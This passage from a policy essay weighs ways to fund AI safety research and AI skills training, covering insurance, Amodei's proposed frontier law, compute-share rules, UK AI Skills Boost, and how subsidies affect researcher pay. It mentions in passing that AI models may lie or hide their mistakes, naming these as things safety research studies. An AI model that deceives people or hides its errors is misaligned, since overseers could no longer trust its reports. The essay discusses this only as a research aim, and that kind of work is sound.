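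Some research would still need public grants. An insurer gains only from research that prevents claims it would have to pay. Every policy has a limit, the public bears any harm beyond it, and human extinction would lead to no claims. An insurer also has little reason to fund research that may take ten years to produce results. Premiums will be hard to set because no AI catastrophe has happened yet, although insurers have had to price other rare disasters, including nuclear accidents and terrorism.

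### Dario Amodei's conditions

The most detailed proposal from a developer came from Anthropic's chief executive on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had already called in September for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The sequel, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. Its five parts, as summarised by Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, are:

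- risk assessments before a company trains a powerful new model or uses one internally
- independent testing, with a government power to block unsafe models
- outside evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one
- safety standards that a company must meet before it can advance its models further

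Companies would have to do enough safety research to pass the tests, or the government could stop them. The law would not set how much they spend, which avoids arguments about percentages and would let a company that found a cheap way to make its models safe keep the savings. A company whose models already passed would have no reason to do more.

The waiting period would help safety research more directly, by giving safety researchers access to a new model before the people building its successor. Anthropic is trying a shorter version, in which it won't use a new leading model for research into improving the next generation until 14 days after training ends. During the wait, staff can use the model for safety and security research once the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

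Amodei also wants to keep existing liability law, under which companies pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and thinks obeying the new rules should not be a defence. This conflicts with Trout's plan, which works best when a developer is liable whether or not it was at fault. Under Amodei's version, an insurer would owe nothing for an accident that reasonable care couldn't have prevented, so it would gain little from research into methods that go beyond what a careful company already does.

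Some critics think the plan is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that people can't control. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the plan's five parts but doubts that the reports and tests will have much force. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept a separate one that it takes more seriously.

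*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), written after the September essay, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. An industry-wide slowdown can protect whoever is ahead. But Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, and a law would leave less of the decision to him.

### Telling safety work from capability work

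Any rule that counts safety spending needs a definition of safety research. A method for finding out why a model lies may also help its developer correct the model's mistakes and make it more useful. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities work, and a company will always know more about the purpose of its research than a regulator does.

The group's solution is to make companies publish the code and results of all work done with the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used the share for capability research would pay for all of that research and give its competitors the results. The requirement would start at about 5% of computing, low enough that little would be lost if companies wasted all of it, and rise if the system worked. The group admits that companies might keep their best models and methods out of the safety experiments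 to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) draw the line differently, counting work as capability research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. Each company would log its computing jobs, sort them with the help of AI and human reviewers, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capability category. An outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen accept that they have no precise definition and that determined companies could cheat a basic version of the system. They think stronger checks could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's computing, the error would be larger than the 5% safety share the AI Futures Project would start with.

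Anthropic doesn't yet keep accounts of this kind. According to Gan, the company's stock-market filing says it plans its computing as a single pool and doesn't assess each type of work separately.

A strict definition could also discourage useful research, because a safety project that happened to improve the model would count against the company's capability limit. In Gan's model, if safety work also speeds up capability research, giving it more computing causes less delay and costs customers less, so the regulator can require more of it. A regulator who doesn't know about this overlap requires too little safety work.

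### Secrecy and long-term research

A company that pays for safety research can do it in-house and keep the results private. A commenter on the forum post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* argues that outsiders can't tell from published papers what share of the labs' research is safety research, because the labs publish so little about their most advanced models.

Anthropic's recent dealings with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, show how much a developer may withhold. Anthropic let METR examine internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's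 work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This evidence concerned the speed of research, but a company could make the same argument, sometimes correctly, about any safety method that also helps to train better models.

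Amodei answers the wider charge that companies have no reason to share safety work by arguing that good practice attracts talented staff. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may well happen, but the evidence is his own account. This incentive also works best for practices that job applicants can see and understand, which leaves out a lot of technical research.

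Long-term research is harder to get from any of these rules. A developer that must keep its risk below a limit this month will pay for better monitoring before it pays for a theory that may help in five years. The AI Futures Project says its own preferred scheme, a cap on each company's risk, may not reward long-run safety research enough. Amodei's tests and safety standards would probably have the same weakness. A compulsory share of computing could do better, especially if companies gave part of it to non-profits, because researchers without a product to release can work on problems that no regulator is testing for yet.

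## The case for publicly backed AI training for workers

The case for publicly funding AI training rests largely on spillovers. Workers can take new skills to another employer, so firms may buy too little training even when it would be worth the cost.

Britain tested this idea with the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund, which offered grants in 2024 to small and medium-sized firms in fields such as law, accounting and consultancy. DSIT's *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (2026), which the research company Ipsos carried out, lists the three market failures that the department hoped to correct:

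- Firms fear that competitors will poach the staff they train.
- They lack information about which AI training would be useful.
- Small firms have less money and time for training than large ones.

### Poaching, worked through

Suppose a course costs a firm £2,000 and makes the employee who takes it worth an extra £1,200 a year. If the firm expects the employee to stay for 18 months, it expects to get back only £1,800, so it doesn't fund the course. But if the skill lasts five years, it is worth £6,000, and the other £4,200 would go to later employers or, through higher pay, to the worker. The firm therefore turns down a course with a net gain of £4,000 because its own share of the gain is £200 less than the cost.

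If the government pays half, the firm spends £1,000, still expects £1,800 back and buys the course. The public has spent £1,000 to bring about training worth £4,000 more than the £2,000 it cost.

The grant adds training only at firms that expect the employee to stay for between 10 and 20 months, and officials can't tell which firms those are. The training earns a firm £100 a month, so the firm breaks even after 20 months without a grant and after 10 months with one. A firm that expects its employee to stay for three years would have paid for the course anyway, so the grant only saves it £1,000. A firm that expects the employee to leave within ten months won't pay for the course even with the grant.

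An AI skill may also not stay useful for five years. If new software makes the course obsolete after 18 months, the total benefit is £1,800, so the firm was right to decline and the grant pays for training that costs more than it is worth. The poaching argument is therefore stronger for lasting skills, such as spotting errors in an AI system's work, than for knowledge of one product's menus.

Many workers don't have £2,000 to spare for training, even if it would raise their pay, and they can't easily tell which courses a future employer will value. Workers whose jobs AI may replace are in a worse position, because their employers have little reason to train them for work elsewhere. The state has a reason to help them, since it would otherwise pay some of the cost of their unemployment.

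### Information, money and time

Employers often don't know what AI training to buy. According to *AI Skills Boost*, by Skills England's chair, Smith (2026), the government skills agency reported in 2025 that many employers, particularly smaller ones, poorly understood what AI skills are and what their staff need to learn. A UK government briefing from June 2026 describes the available training as scattered and lacking clear, shared benchmarks. If buyers can't tell a good course from a bad one, good providers struggle to charge more, and some firms will sensibly buy nothing.

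Grants alone can't solve this problem. The Flexible AI Upskilling Fund left firms to find their own courses, and some couldn't find a suitable one even after the government had agreed to pay half the cost. The fund's evaluation suggests offering a list of pre-approved courses.

About 24% of British firms with fewer than ten staff use AI, against 44% of those with 250 or more, according to figures in the UK government's *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands*. This gap alone doesn't prove a market failure, because a plumber may have less use for AI than a bank. The better argument is that banks are reluctant to lend for training, since they can't repossess a skill if the borrower defaults. A 50% grant helps, but the firm still has to find the other half and give its staff time off to train. Some of the smallest firms told Ipsos that they couldn't afford their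 half.

### Five ways to pay for training

Governments use several designs, which differ in who makes the decisions as well as who pays.

| Design | Who pays | Who teaches | Who chooses the course | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free online courses (AI Skills Boost) | Companies pay for the courses, the state for a website and outreach | Mostly technology companies | The worker | Courses completed |
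| Match-funded grants (Flexible AI Upskilling Fund) | The state up to half, the firm the rest | An accredited provider | The firm | Productivity, use of AI, pay |
| Apprenticeships (AI and automation practitioner) | Mainly a levy on large employers, while each employer pays wages | A training provider and the employer | The employer, within a national standard | Passing an assessment |
| Scholarships (Spärck AI Scholarships) | The state pays fees and living costs, and companies offer placements and mentors | Universities | The student | A degree and a career in AI |
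| Tax relief (proposed US credit) | The firm, which then pays less tax | Colleges and employers | The firm | Workers trained and hired |

Under the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund, a firm chose a course and then applied for a grant, explaining who would attend and how it planned to use AI afterwards. If it won, it bought the training and then claimed the money. DSIT let firms choose partly because its officials didn't know what training businesses needed. It had hoped for 4,000 applications so that it could fund half the applicants and compare them with the rest in a randomised trial, but too few firms applied. Having to pay half gives firms a reason to pick a course they will use, and some firms said it had encouraged them to finish the training.

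Apprenticeships tie training to a job from the start. Employers helped write Skills England's standard for the *Artificial intelligence (AI) and automation practitioner* apprenticeship, which the agency approved for delivery in December 2025. The employer gets some work from apprentices while they train, so it loses less if they leave afterwards. Skills Bootcamps are shorter courses for people who may not have an employer yet. West Northamptonshire Council advertises one in AI and automation that lasts 8 to 12 weeks, is free to the learner and ends with a guaranteed job interview. An interview is a much weaker commitment than a job, but it puts employers in touch with people the state has trained.

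The Spärck scholarships cover up to 100 master's students at nine universities. In June 2026 the UK government promised £4 million more to sponsor up to 50 placements at companies such as BT and Universal Music Group (*Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*). That comes to £80,000 a placement if the money pays for nothing else. Like conversion courses, which retrain graduates of other subjects, the scholarships aim to produce AI specialists.

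Tax relief requires the least work from officials, because a company trains someone, reports the cost and pays less tax. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, proposed such credits in June 2026 for companies that train and hire AI workers, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce* (2026). Companies don't have to compete for a limited fund, but a credit, like a grant, can reward training that a company had already planned. A small firm that makes little profit may also owe too little tax to benefit, unless the government pays it the difference in cash.

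### AI Skills Boost

Britain's largest programme is AI Skills Boost, which Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced in June 2025. The original target was to train 7.5 million workers by 2030 with the help of 11 companies, according to Westminster Brief. In January 2026 the government raised the target to 10 million, nearly a third of the workforce, including at least 2 million people in small and medium-sized firms.

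The original partners were Accenture, Amazon, Barclays, BT, Google, IBM, Intuit, Microsoft, Sage, Salesforce and SAS. Cisco, the training company Multiverse, several business associations and the National Health Service have since joined. The health service matters mostly because it is Britain's largest employer.

The professional services firm PwC runs much of the programme. It won a £4 million contract to build and run a website, the AI Skills Hub, from December 2024 to March 2026, according to UKRI (2025), the state research funder that awarded the contract. PwC designed the site with UKRI's innovation agency and became the delivery partner for AI Skills Boost in January 2026. The £4 million also paid for research, outreach and support for businesses, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another minister said in an answer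 on Parallel Parliament that the companies supply their courses "at no cost to government".

The government has since sought a cheaper contract. In August, DSIT's *Invitation to Tender* (2026) offered up to £1.5 million for a single site to replace the existing two, under a contract from October 2026 to March 2029. By then the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had dissolved DSIT and merged most of its work into the business department, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*.

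Workers create an account and choose a course. Some courses take under 20 minutes and teach simple tasks such as drafting text. To earn a government-backed virtual badge, a worker must complete a course that covers all six skills in Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026):

- writing clear instructions for AI tools
- using them for routine tasks
- using simple software to automate work
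- adjusting a tool's settings to get better results
- understanding the risks of using AI
- analysing information with AI, including checking it for errors

A 20-minute course on all six would spend little more than three minutes on each. Skills England checks what a course contains, and the badge shows that someone finished it. An employer who sees the badge on a CV can't tell from it whether the holder can spot a mistake in an AI-written report.

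The risk that other firms will poach trained workers can't justify public funding for a course this short. DSIT puts the average worker's output at about £77,000 a year, so 20 minutes of work is worth around £15, and no firm would refuse to spend that for fear of losing the employee. A better justification is that the badge and the benchmark may give useful information to employers who don't know where to start.

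### Counting completions

The programme measures progress mainly by the number of courses completed, which was 1,001,147 in January 2026 and more than 1.7 million by June. DSIT's *AI Skills Boost* (2026) explains that the January figure came from the companies and included training for their own staff, as well as advanced courses in subjects such as machine learning. The department would not publish a breakdown by company or course, citing commercial sensitivity. One person can complete several courses, so the number of people trained is probably lower.

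Few of these people seem to have come through the government's site. On the day ministers announced the first million completions, PwC UK (2026) reported that the site had about 2,000 registered users after its first seven months. The number had risen to 65,965 by 24 April, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but that is still small compared with the companies' totals. The companies would probably have trained many of their own employees anyway.

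DSIT estimates that the programme could add more than £7.5 billion a year to the economy, but calls this figure highly uncertain. It reaches the figure by assuming that 10 million workers, who each produce £77,000 a year, would produce 1% more. It is hard to believe that 20 minutes of training would add £770 a year to someone's output.

But a programme this cheap can be worthwhile with a much smaller gain. If all 10 million workers took a 20-minute course, the lost working time would cost about £150 million and the two website contracts £5.5 million. A 0.02% increase in their output for one year would cover both. Ministers also quote an estimate of up to £140 billion a year, but that is for AI adoption across the whole economy, most of which would happen without a government course.

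The government also funds some in-person training. In November 2026, four projects in Barnsley, a town in northern England, won a share of just over £800,000 to teach AI skills to groups including care workers, builders and women returning to work, according to the Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026). In-person training costs more per person but may reach people who would never register on a website.

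### What the companies gain

A technology company that offers free training can gain future customers. The courses on the Hub include Gemini for Google Workspace, which teaches people to use Google's AI in Google's office software. Employers have a reason to buy a product their staff already know, and a reason not to switch later. Offering an online course to one more person costs very little, so the company doesn't need many new customers to recover the expense.

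In *AI Skills Hub risks 'copy and paste of past failure'*, an article for the trade newspaper FE Week, Patel (2026) found that only four of the 137 courses from Microsoft, Google and Amazon on the AI Skills Hub charged a fee, compared with about 60% of all courses on the site. The companies with the most software to sell give nearly all their courses away, while many other providers use the site to find paying students. Sue Pember of HOLEX, a network of adult education providers, warned that the site could become "a marketing tool for selling high-cost courses". An earlier government platform of free online courses closed after two years amid unreliable figures.

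Content Design London's *The public deserves services that are useful, usable and safe* complains that the public got 14 links to existing courses for a reported £4.1 million. This criticism leaves out the other work the contract paid for, and helping people find a good existing course is a fair way to correct a lack of information. But the criticism is valid against any claim that the programme created the training.

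Training on a particular product can be useful to workers. Someone whose office uses Microsoft software needs to know how to use it, and learning to write clear instructions for one chatbot helps with most others. But a supplier that provides the training may leave out information that would hurt sales, such as when its product is unreliable or when a cheaper one would do.

Skills England's benchmark limits this risk by naming no products and requiring every badge course to cover risks and error-checking, so a product demonstration alone shouldn't qualify. A course can still teach all six skills using only one company's tools. Skills England developed the benchmark with industry experts. Skills England's chair also co-chairs a government advisory council whose members include senior figures from Multiverse and techUK, both partners in the programme. Government guidance from June 2026 goes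 further and describes good AI training by how providers plan, deliver and update it, whatever the tools. The UK government says sector bodies could use these principles to approve providers.

An independent assessor would be a stronger safeguard, because a company that both teaches a course and certifies the results has an incentive to pass everyone. Under an earlier version of the AI apprenticeship, an organisation on an official register tested each apprentice at the end, according to Skills England. An assessor could also ask learners to complete a task with a tool they hadn't trained on, to check whether they had learned more than one product. Independent assessment would be expensive for a 20-minute course, but it makes more sense for training that lasts weeks, where employers may rely on the certificate when they hire.

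### The United States and India

The United States has no equivalent of AI Skills Boost in law. In August 2025 the Labor Department encouraged states to use existing federal job-training grants to teach AI literacy, which required no new legislation. Congress has moved more slowly. The National Science Foundation (NSF) AI Education Act, which would fund scholarships, fellowships and professional development for students, teachers and workers, passed the House Science Committee 33–0 in June 2026. A similar bill cleared the same committee in September 2024 (Axios, 2024) but never became law.

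By 17 September 2026, none of the AI bills that the committee approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte said Congress could combine them into one bill for a vote in December. The NSF bill would mostly support students and teachers, so an accountant who wants a short course now would get less from it than from the British programme. However, it would leave less of the teaching to companies with software to sell than the British programme does.

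India also relies on technology companies, but one of its programmes separates basic from intensive training. In August 2026 the National Skill Development Corporation, a public-private partnership under the skills ministry, launched a scheme with Amazon's cloud business. It will give 150,000 people in smaller cities access to Amazon's online courses and choose 10,000 of them for longer training, with instructors and mentors, in subjects such as programming, databases and security. Those who finish the longer training will receive an Amazon certificate and a chance to interview with local employers, according to Mukherjee's *Skill ministry, Amazon launch nationwide cloud, AI skilling programme*.

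The longer course should teach learners much more than a 20-minute one and is meant to lead to a technical job. But Amazon supplies the material and its name is on the certificate, so the scheme lacks even the limited protection that the British benchmark provides. Learners who know only Amazon's systems are also most useful to employers that buy from Amazon.

Longer courses are harder to finish. India's National AI Skilling Initiative, a separate scheme that began in March 2026, offers a 33-hour course in four modules. Of the 60,253 people who enrolled in its first phase, 4,620 had finished two modules and only 552 had finished all four when the government reported its progress, according to Asianet Newsable's *National AI Skilling Initiative sees 60,253 enrolments in Phase I*. Some were probably still studying, but a government that measures success by completions still has a strong reason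 to prefer 20-minute courses.

In August 2026 Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised to train 10 million young people in AI skills within a year. Britain aims to train the same number by 2030. Mukherjee reports in *PM Modi announces AI training for 10 million youth* that India's skills ministry had told parliament it had made no specific assessment of the demand for AI skills.

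## The case that subsidies raise pay and replace private spending

Some economists question governments' assumption that subsidising research and training will get more of it done, because new researchers take time to train. If only a few people can do a job, employers who receive grants will compete for them, and much of the money may end up as higher pay for people already doing the work.

### Goolsbee and Romer on scientists' pay

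The best-known evidence is Goolsbee's (1998) *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, which compared US federal spending on research and development (R&D) with scientists' wages. Most R&D spending goes on salaries, and Goolsbee found that a significant part of any increase went into higher pay. Federal R&D spending rose by 11% as a share of GDP during the defence build-up of 1980–84, and Goolsbee estimated that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, mining and civil engineers, who had little to do with defence, got no such rise. This makes it more likely that the spending caused the increases.

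Companies without government money also have to match the higher pay, so their own research becomes more expensive and they do less of it. Goolsbee concluded that standard estimates of how well R&D policy works may be 30–50% too high. Even if an estimate is 50% too high, the true effect is still two-thirds of it.

The economist Paul Romer used these results to argue for a different kind of subsidy. Research grants and tax credits increase the demand for scientists, but Romer (2001) argued in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* that American universities were not producing many more of them in response. Students are unlikely to respond to higher pay they don't know about. Romer's research assistant asked 60 leading graduate departments in science, mathematics and engineering for information, and none supplied the range of salaries their graduates earned. By comparison, seven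 of ten business schools included salary figures in their application packs.

Romer also thought that universities had reasons to keep science courses small. A university with many humanities professors can't easily move its budget to physics, and science departments can keep their teaching loads down by grading harshly. At a sample of selective universities, 54% of students in second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, against 85% in English.

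Romer's solution was to subsidise the supply of scientists and engineers. The government could pay colleges roughly $10,000 for each additional science or engineering degree, and offer students portable fellowships worth $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study. Romer suggested awarding some fellowships at random to test whether they worked. National exams would help stop colleges from relabelling other degrees as science.

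### How much of the money buys extra people

The size of the problem depends on the supply elasticity, the percentage rise in the number of people doing a job when its pay rises by one per cent. Call it *e*. If pay rises by *p* per cent, the number of researchers rises by *e* × *p* per cent. Total spending is the number of researchers times their pay, so for small changes it rises by the sum of the two:

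rise in spending = *p* + *e* × *p* = (1 + *e*) × *p*

Higher pay therefore accounts for 1/(1 + *e*) of the rise in spending, and additional workers account for the remaining *e*/(1 + *e*). The table shows what happens when total spending rises by 10%.

| Supply elasticity | More researchers | Higher pay | Cost of each extra researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1.2% | 8.8% | 8.1 salaries |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 3 salaries |
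| 1 | 5% | 5% | 2 salaries |
| 4 | 8% | 2% | 1.25 salaries |

The last column is high because existing researchers get the pay rise too. Suppose a country has 100 safety researchers, each earning £100,000, and spends another £1 million on pay in the field. With an elasticity of 0.5, about £667,000 goes to the original 100 and the rest pays for 3.3 newcomers, so each newcomer costs the country about £300,000.

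The calculation assumes that researchers are equally good and earn the same, that salaries are the only cost, and that total spending rises by 10%, with no private money withdrawn. The assumption about costs matters a lot in AI, where experiments need expensive computing. If salaries make up a share *s* of spending, and each researcher uses a fixed amount of computing at a fixed price, a 10% rise in spending increases the number of researchers by 10%/(1 + *s*/*e*). With an elasticity *e* of 0.5, that is 5% when salaries are half of all spending and 7.1% when they are a fifth.

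The supply of researchers also becomes more elastic over time. In the first few months, a funder can only hire people who already have the skills. After a year or two, researchers from neighbouring fields can retrain, and after five or six years new doctoral graduates arrive. A one-year budget increase may therefore mostly raise pay, while a dependable ten-year programme brings in far more people. This is a good reason for HM Treasury to say how many years AISI's extra £120 million will cover.

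Estimates of the elasticity vary widely. Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, found that when the market value of patents in a field rose by 1%, only 0.14% more inventors applied for patents in it. The figure fell from 0.17 before 1996 to 0.07 afterwards, a decline they link to growing specialisation. But inventors may receive only a small part of a patent's value, so their response to a 1% rise in their own pay could be much greater.

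### What AI researchers earn and where they work

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on AI researchers. It links the publications of 42,000 people in the United States to census records of their jobs and earnings from 2001 to 2021. The number working in industry rose from about 7,500 in the first decade to 18,000 in the second, while their average pay rose by around 30% after inflation. If higher pay had caused all of that growth, the elasticity of labor supply would be about three. The real figure is probably lower, because some of these people would have entered the field anyway and others moved from universities.

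Extra money clearly did raise pay at the top. The highest-paid 1% in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars, while pay for the highest-paid 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. By May 2026, pay ranged from about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for a few stars, according to rough estimates in Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026). Epoch AI points out that a star can earn this much without being hundreds of times better than a postdoc. Nearly a billion people use ChatGPT, so a small improvement to the model is worth a great deal, and two good researchers can't replace one with slightly better judgement about which experiments to run.

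The government can't offer anything close to this. AISI's advert *Expression of Interest- Red Team*, for people who attack AI models to find their weaknesses, says that most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist* advertises a safety research job, also in London, at £260,000 to £370,000. AISI also contributes an unusually generous 28.97% of base salary to pensions, but even its best-paid recruits would earn far less than Anthropic's minimum. At the middle of each range, £10 million would pay the salaries of 95 people at AISI or 32 at Anthropic.

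Goolsbee's effect therefore seems to work mostly in reverse here, because AI companies' spending raises what governments and universities must pay safety researchers. If AISI spreads its extra £120 million over three years, the annual increase will equal about 0.4% of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025, too little to affect the pay of AI specialists in general. Public money could still push up pay in a very small specialism, such as testing whether models can help someone make a biological weapon.

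Akcigit and colleagues found that industry's share of AI researchers rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, and that the share of academics leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over roughly the 2010s. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later. They earned 63% more than researchers who moved between universities, and after three years published 64% fewer papers. The drop in publishing is a particular loss for safety research.

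Public money may help companies choose whom to hire, because a grant that pays for a good paper can also bring its author to the attention of companies like Anthropic or Google. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) compared people whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar people whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the likelihood of moving to a top firm by 2–6 percentage points over the next one to three years.

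Some evidence suggests that professors are not leaving for industry in large numbers. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that only 7.5% of the academics who left North American computing departments in 2025 went to industry. Most of the others retired or moved to another university. But 46% of the 98 departments with unfilled posts gave rejected offers as the main reason, so universities may lose more people before hiring them than after. Departures have also continued in 2026. The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026) reports that the dean of Stanford's business school worries about losing professors to AI companies, and that those away this year include Chad Jones, whose estimates support far more spending on AI risk.

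Companies attract researchers with resources as well as pay. Anca Dragan, a professor at Berkeley, joined Google DeepMind because frontier safety research needed data, computing and budgets, according to the Chinese outlet 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). Publicly funded computing might persuade such researchers to stay at universities without raising anyone's pay.

### Money that others would have spent

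A subsidy can also have less effect because it crowds out private spending. Romer treats this as a separate problem from higher pay, and the two compound each other. If private funders withdraw £1 for every £3 of public money, and the supply elasticity is 0.5, only 22% of the public money goes towards extra researchers.

Scott Wallsten, then an economist at Stanford, found that small American firms that won federal research grants seemed to cut other funding by about as much, leaving little or no net increase. In *The R&D Boondoggle*, Wallsten proposes rewarding officials for choosing socially useful projects and penalising them, or at least not rewarding them, for funding what firms would do unaided. He admits that this would be hard to do, since nobody can observe what a firm would have done without the grant.

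Public funding for training AI specialists has the same problem. New doctoral graduates in machine learning and related fields typically earn $450,000 to $650,000 in their first year at financial trading firms, according to The Business Times' *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs*. These firms already pay for training. G-Research in London, for example, funds 43 doctoral students at eight British universities without expecting them to join the firm or study anything related to finance. If the government funded the same students, G-Research might keep the money, or it might fund others, in which case the country would still gain. The outcome depends on whether there are enough good applicants and university places.

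Charities may react similarly. If AISI pays for a project that Coefficient Giving would have funded, the charity can spend its money on another safety project or on something unrelated. Total spending on safety research rises only in the first case.

### When safety work makes models more capable

Some critics worry that public money for safety research could make AI more dangerous by helping companies build better models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the most successful safety methods, is an example. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017 with Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT, which helped set off the commercial race that many safety researchers now want to slow.

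A method can leave safety researchers worse off if it speeds up dangerous AI more than it speeds up their work. Suppose it saves them six months of work but brings the next dangerous model forward by eight. They have, in effect, lost two months of preparation. If it brings the model forward by only two months, they gain four. Nobody can measure these effects in advance, and publishing a method lets every developer, including careless ones, use it to build more capable models.

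But companies would probably have found many of these methods themselves, so a grant may bring them forward only slightly. A funder can also choose work with little commercial value, such as tests for dangerous capabilities or ways to detect deception. Companies are least likely to pay for such work, so funding it also reduces crowding out. Some risk remains, because a developer can use a test that finds a model's weaknesses to improve the model.

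### Why general AI courses don't produce safety researchers

Short courses in using AI reach the most people but add no safety researchers. If all 10 million workers whom Britain aims to train took a 20-minute course, they would spend 3.3 million hours on it in total, about as much time as 500 people would spend on four-year doctorates.

Romer's policy has a related weakness when the aim is safety. Romer wanted more scientists in private industry, so a student who took a fellowship and then joined a company counted as a success. A government that wants safety researchers could see the same outcome as a failure.

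Courses can still help if aimed at people who already know how to do research. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suggest that affordable online courses and interdisciplinary projects would make it easier for researchers to change fields, which would make their supply more elastic. A physicist moving into AI safety, for example, might need only a few months of training.

### Where more researchers could come from

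Later research is more favourable to subsidies than Goolsbee's. Fornaro (2026), in *The impact of R&D policies*, reviewed about 20 years of studies and concluded that public support generally increases private R&D. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used changes in defence budgets to separate the effect of government spending from growth industries would have had anyway. They found that a 10% increase in government-funded R&D led to 5–6% more private R&D.

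Some of the increase in private spending could be higher pay, and the economist Russell Thomson warns that most studies have not checked for this. Long-run data from a panel of OECD countries suggest that the problem is real but limited, since subsidies increased business spending on research by 20–30% more than they increased research jobs. In the formula above, that implies an elasticity of roughly three to five, so most of the money would bring in extra people. However, these are averages across whole economies, so they are weak evidence about a field where a few hundred people have the relevant experience.

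Grants tied to training can be better value than general subsidies because they pay newcomers without raising everyone else's salary. With an elasticity of 0.5, a general subsidy costs three salaries for each extra researcher. A fellowship that costs one salary is better value if more than a third of its fellows stay in the field and would not have entered it otherwise. That share is fairly low, but a programme that mostly funds people already on their way into safety research could easily fall short of it.

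Other fields could supply many safety researchers. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced in July 2026 that he was joining OpenAI's safety division, minutes after winning the Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, as Tiku (2026) reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*. Safety research can therefore grow faster than it could by relying on existing safety researchers, although this example involves a company's hiring rather than public funding.

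Foreign researchers have responded strongly to new opportunities. Romer reports that between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates that American universities gave to foreigners doubled from 4,500 to 9,000 a year, while the number going to citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000. But this supply depends on immigration policy. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found that the number of new computer science doctoral students fell by 15% in 2025, and it lists visa problems among the likely reasons for a wider fall in enrolment. Recruiting abroad may also only move existing safety researchers between countries, which reduces a global risk much less than training new ones.

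AI agents could weaken the sceptics' argument further. If agents take over much of the coding and testing, funders can get more research by buying computing, and salaries become a smaller share of the cost. But Epoch AI expects the best researchers to earn even more when each of them can direct many agents. AISI would then need fewer people for routine work but would find the best researchers even harder to hire.

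## Whether public grants and computing access produce more safety research

Suppose AISI gives a university team £450,000 to study how AI models hide their mistakes. Supporters of public funding expect the team to do research that it would otherwise have dropped because nobody can sell the results. Sceptics think the team would have found the money elsewhere, or that it will use the grant to hire someone away from another safety project. People who want AI developers to pay for safety research also worry that academics without access to the strongest models will write papers the companies can't use.

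The easiest way to test these views is to look at what rejected applicants do next. Supporters would expect most of them to work on something else, while sceptics would expect many to do much the same research with other funding.

### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research, the part of safety research that seeks ways to make AI systems do what people intend. It started with over £15 million and backers including Canada's AI Safety Institute, the British public funders UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Anthropic, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and several smaller funds. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors were to supply venture capital for companies selling alignment products, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute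 launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's safety institute and three more funds joined, which raised the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money. The announcements give amounts only for Amazon's and OpenAI's contributions, so they don't show how much of the £27 million is public.

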